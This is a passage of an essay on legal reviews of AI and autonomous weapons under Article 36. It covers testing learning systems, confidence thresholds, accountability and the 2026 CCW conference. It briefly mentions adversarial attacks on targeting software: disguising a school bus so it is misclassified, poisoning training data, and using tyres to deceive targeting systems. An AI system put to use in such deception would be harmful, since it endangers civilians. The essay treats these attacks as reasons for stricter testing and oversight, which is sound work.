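It is unclear how a machine could pass such a test. A reviewer can check a tank recogniser because every test picture has a right answer, but there are no agreed answers about when civilian harm is excessive. Jensen himself quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who doubts that a system can learn proportionality from examples, because it would need precise labels for a standard that is arguably vague on purpose. Even if Jensen is right about the law, a reviewer today would struggle to approve a weapon on that basis. Boothby's conditions allow far fewer uses, but a reviewer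 can check them by measuring the recogniser's errors, examining the data on civilian movements, and testing whether the weapon stays within its area and stops on time.

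## Does the method hold for weapons that learn, and is new law needed?

A reviewer who measures a tank recogniser's error rate assumes that the weapon will behave in the field as it did in the test. Machine learning weakens that assumption. A learning system derives its rules from examples, such as thousands of labelled pictures of vehicles, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Some developers freeze the software before the weapon enters service, while others retrain it later or let it keep learning in use.

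### How learning strains a review

In *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, Goussac and Liivoja (2026) observe that companies increasingly supply military AI as a service and update it while the armed forces are using it. The version a reviewer approves in March may therefore have been replaced by June. A weapon that learns in service can also develop what Buchan calls "emergent behaviour", which nobody saw during testing.

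Even software that never changes can make decisions its developers can't explain. Many learning systems are neural networks, whose decisions come from a very large number of numerical settings. Buchan warns that without an explanation, a good record of telling combatants from civilians may be "more luck than judgement". If every training picture of an enemy tank has snow in it, the software may learn to recognise snow instead of tanks, and it would still do well on test pictures from the same winter.

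Enemy interference may also make test results unreliable on the battlefield. Buchan describes changing the appearance of a school bus so that a system classifies it as a military transport. An enemy who tampers with the training data could cause errors that ordinary tests wouldn't reveal.

This can require a lot of testing. A weapon with a true error rate of 1% would identify 300 objects in a row without a mistake only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so a tester who sees 300 faultless trials can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 faultless trials. Both figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble battlefield conditions. If an update changes how the software recognises objects, the tester may have to start again.

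The state may not be able to do this work alone. Goussac and Liivoja point out that private developers hold much of the necessary information and may want to protect it as a trade secret, although the legal duty to review stays with the state.

### Breaking a rule into capabilities

Boothby's response is *AI Warfare and the Law* (2025), a book that the U.S. Naval War College published free of charge. He decided to write it in late 2023, while reading Jonathan Kwik's doctoral thesis, because earlier work, including his own, had treated AI in war too generally. He breaks each rule of weapons law and targeting law into the capabilities an AI system needs to comply with it. He doesn't claim to have found every capability, and he invites corrections.

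One example is the rule on doubt in Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, which requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Boothby's slides for *AI Warfare and the Law*, a talk on his book of the same name, divide the problem into questions about what the system can do. The table's left column restates these questions as capabilities, and the right column suggests how a reviewer might test each one.

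| Capability | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Distinguish combatants, civilians and people *hors de combat* (out of the fight, for example because they have surrendered) | Present soldiers who are fighting, surrendering or lying wounded, along with armed and unarmed civilians |
| Recognise doubt | Present people in smoke, at dusk or half hidden, and check whether the system's confidence falls as its errors rise |
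| Apply the rule on doubt | Check that the system holds its fire when its confidence is low |
| Use reliable biometrics, such as face recognition | Repeat the tests with people and conditions that were absent from the training data |

Recognising doubt is probably the hardest of these. Recognition software usually gives a score with its answer, but a score of 95% is informative only if answers with that score are right about 95 times in 100. A system can meet that standard on the test range and still give scores that are too high when it encounters something new, which is when doubt matters most.

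Someone must also choose the score below which the weapon holds its fire. Article 50 gives no number, and Britain declared when it ratified the Protocol that the rule applies only to "substantial doubt". Boothby's breakdown therefore shows that the legal judgement lies in choosing this threshold, which an engineer can't do by testing alone.

Boothby asks for realistic testing and distinguishes what a weapon can do from what it will do. A demonstration that a weapon can identify a wounded soldier is weak evidence that it will do so in dust and confusion. He also asks whether someone else, such as the operator, could apply targeting law. A weapon that can't detect when an identification is doubtful might therefore pass review if it refers every identification to a person who has the time and information to check it.

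This approach works fairly well for opaque software, because the reviewer can test a capability without knowing how the software achieves it. But the tests must include the conditions in which a hidden shortcut would fail, as the snow example shows. The reviewer also has a list of tests to repeat after an update.

### Duties before the commander's

Boothby thinks the usual answer, that the commander is always responsible, is too simple. His book sets out the duties of software designers, manufacturers, procurers, testers, legal reviewers, defence officials, commanders and operators. The slides add to this list the people who pass information about the weapon to its users.

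Suppose a designer sets the confidence threshold too low and the testers never try the weapon at dusk. The reviewer forbids its use after sunset, but an official fails to send that condition to the unit. A commander then uses the weapon at dusk, and it kills a farmer. Boothby notes that a machine can't bear criminal responsibility and that a commander who is unaware of a crime lacks the necessary intent and knowledge. The commander might still be at fault for not knowing something he or she should have known.

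For everyone else in the chain, Boothby suggests asking whether the act was within the person's duties, whether they fell below the required standard, and whether a bad outcome resulted. An inquiry would also look for joint causes and the primary cause. In this example, it could fault the designer, the testers and the official without treating any of them as having fired the weapon. Much of the law that would apply to them is domestic, such as contract, employment and product liability law, so identical failures could have different consequences in different countries.

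### What to review, and when to repeat it

In 2016 the lawyer Thompson Chengeta asked whether autonomous weapons fall under Article 36 at all. They might not, because a machine that makes its own attack decisions without meaningful human control can seem more like a fighter than a weapon, and armies do not conduct weapons reviews of fighters.

Buchan's interpretation leaves little room for such a gap. He classifies Israel's Iron Dome, which detects incoming missiles and fires interceptors at them, as a single weapon system because identification leads directly to interception. He classifies Lavender, Israeli software that marks suspected militants as potential targets, as a means of warfare, even though people make the final decision. Boothby's 2025 work likewise covers software that supports human decisions. The classification still matters in the United States, which reviews weapons and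 weapon systems but not means of warfare in general.

Damian Copeland, a lawyer in the Australian Department of Defence, accepts that autonomous weapons need a review but thinks the traditional kind is not enough. Copeland (2025), in *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, proposes testing a weapon against weapons law and against the targeting rules that apply to its autonomous function. The reviewer needs to test whether a drone can recognise a civilian if the drone chooses the target, but may not need to if it only flies itself to a target that a person has chosen.

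Boothby agrees that targeting law belongs in the review of such weapons. He starts from the rules and applies them to the machine, whereas Copeland starts from what the machine does. Copeland's approach should be quicker for a weapon with only one or two autonomous functions, but Boothby's is less likely to miss a rule that nobody expected to matter. For example, his slides include the law of neutrality, which a drone whose only autonomous function is navigation could still break by crossing a neutral country on its way to a lawful target.

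Lawyers also disagree about when to repeat a review. Copeland, Liivoja and Lauren Sanders favour reviewing autonomous weapons throughout their working lives, and Australia's official guide adopts the same policy. Buchan thinks a modified weapon needs a new review only if the change is material. Converting software that defends a state's own networks into software that pursues attackers into their networks would be a material change, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not.

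Buchan's test works well when engineers deliberately change a weapon. A weapon that learns in service can change without anyone deciding to change it, so the armed forces would have to monitor it just to find out whether a material change had occurred. That brings his position close to Copeland's in practice. Boothby's list of capabilities could help, because the armed forces could treat a change as material if it affects how well the weapon performs any of them.

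An army has to review changes to its weapons' software even when it needs them quickly, which makes review harder. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a 2025 symposium at which lawyers and engineers discussed one such case, in which an enemy used tyres to deceive autonomous targeting systems. Buchan accepts that a commander may carry out a review with a legal adviser, but doubts that they would have the technical knowledge to assess AI. A reviewer could perhaps approve a range of changes in advance if the engineers had tested the whole range.

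Goussac and Liivoja find another legal basis for later checks in the Geneva Conventions' duty to ensure respect for the law of war. That duty is not limited to new weapons or to the period before use, so a state may have to keep checking a weapon that learns, even if Article 36 does not require another full review.

Jevglevskaja opens *International Law and Weapons Review* (2022) with a strict ICRC standard for fielding such weapons. States should not use new weapons "prematurely under conditions in which respect for IHL cannot be guaranteed" (IHL is international humanitarian law, or the law of war). This resembles Boothby's insistence on what a weapon will do. Taken literally, it requires more than his method can show, because even 3,000 faultless trials cannot guarantee that a weapon will comply.

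Buchan's more practical answer is that technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may restrict the system to defence, stable surroundings or constant human control, and may refuse it if those limits are inadequate. This is much like Boothby's earlier condition that planners use unsupervised weapons only where they can predict whether civilians will be present.

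### Can national reviews replace a treaty?

Goussac and Liivoja call reviews of military AI "essential but insufficient". Reviewers apply existing law, so they can't decide how much human involvement the law should require or which uses it should forbid. They also can't settle disagreements with another country's reviewers over what existing rules mean. The campaign group Article 36 also argues that national reviews are no substitute for a treaty, and the ICRC wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

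This argument is persuasive on the disputed questions. If lawyers can't agree whether a machine may judge proportionality, two careful reviewers can reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon. A treaty could settle the point, and a ban on some class of weapon would be easier to apply than a rule that requires weighing harm against advantage. But a treaty wouldn't make the many states without a review procedure create one. Goussac and Liivoja themselves expect national reviews to remain necessary for putting any new rules into effect.

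According to van Coller (2025), in *'AI Warfare and the Law' by Bill Boothby*, Boothby considers it "probably unrealistic" to expect new law soon and favours neither absolute bans nor unrestricted development. In his slides, Boothby mentions a possible two-tier approach in the Geneva talks that would prohibit some systems and restrict others, and he describes the outcome as uncertain.

In a review of Boothby's 2016 edition, Kaja Kowalczewska criticises the book for avoiding both morality and legal reform. A possible reply is that weapons reviewers have to apply the law in force, and Buchan supports this by finding that Article 36 requires neither an ethical review nor an assessment of future law. This defends the book better as a handbook for reviewers than as a work of scholarship, since a scholar is free to say that the law is inadequate. The criticism also applies less to Boothby's later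 work, because van Coller credits the 2025 book with practical recommendations for clearer legal guidelines and accountability.

Moral concerns might still enter a review through the Martens Clause, the treaty provision on humanity and public conscience that underlies the final step in the ICRC's guide. Some lawyers think a weapon must satisfy these as separate standards, which could rule out machines that select and kill people. Buchan argues that state practice doesn't support this view and that the clause only helps interpret other rules. A reviewer's answer may therefore depend on which view the state takes.

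### The 2026 review conference

The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus and that states including the United States and Russia blocked the mandate. The parties instead instructed their group of experts to develop an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding.

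The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law governs these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

The final wording followed a night of concessions. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter report sympathetic to a treaty, a draft at about 2 a.m. still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

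Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Boothby's forecast has held so far, although the outcome reflects the consensus rule more than the adequacy of existing law. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without Russian or American consent, but it would bind only the states that joined.
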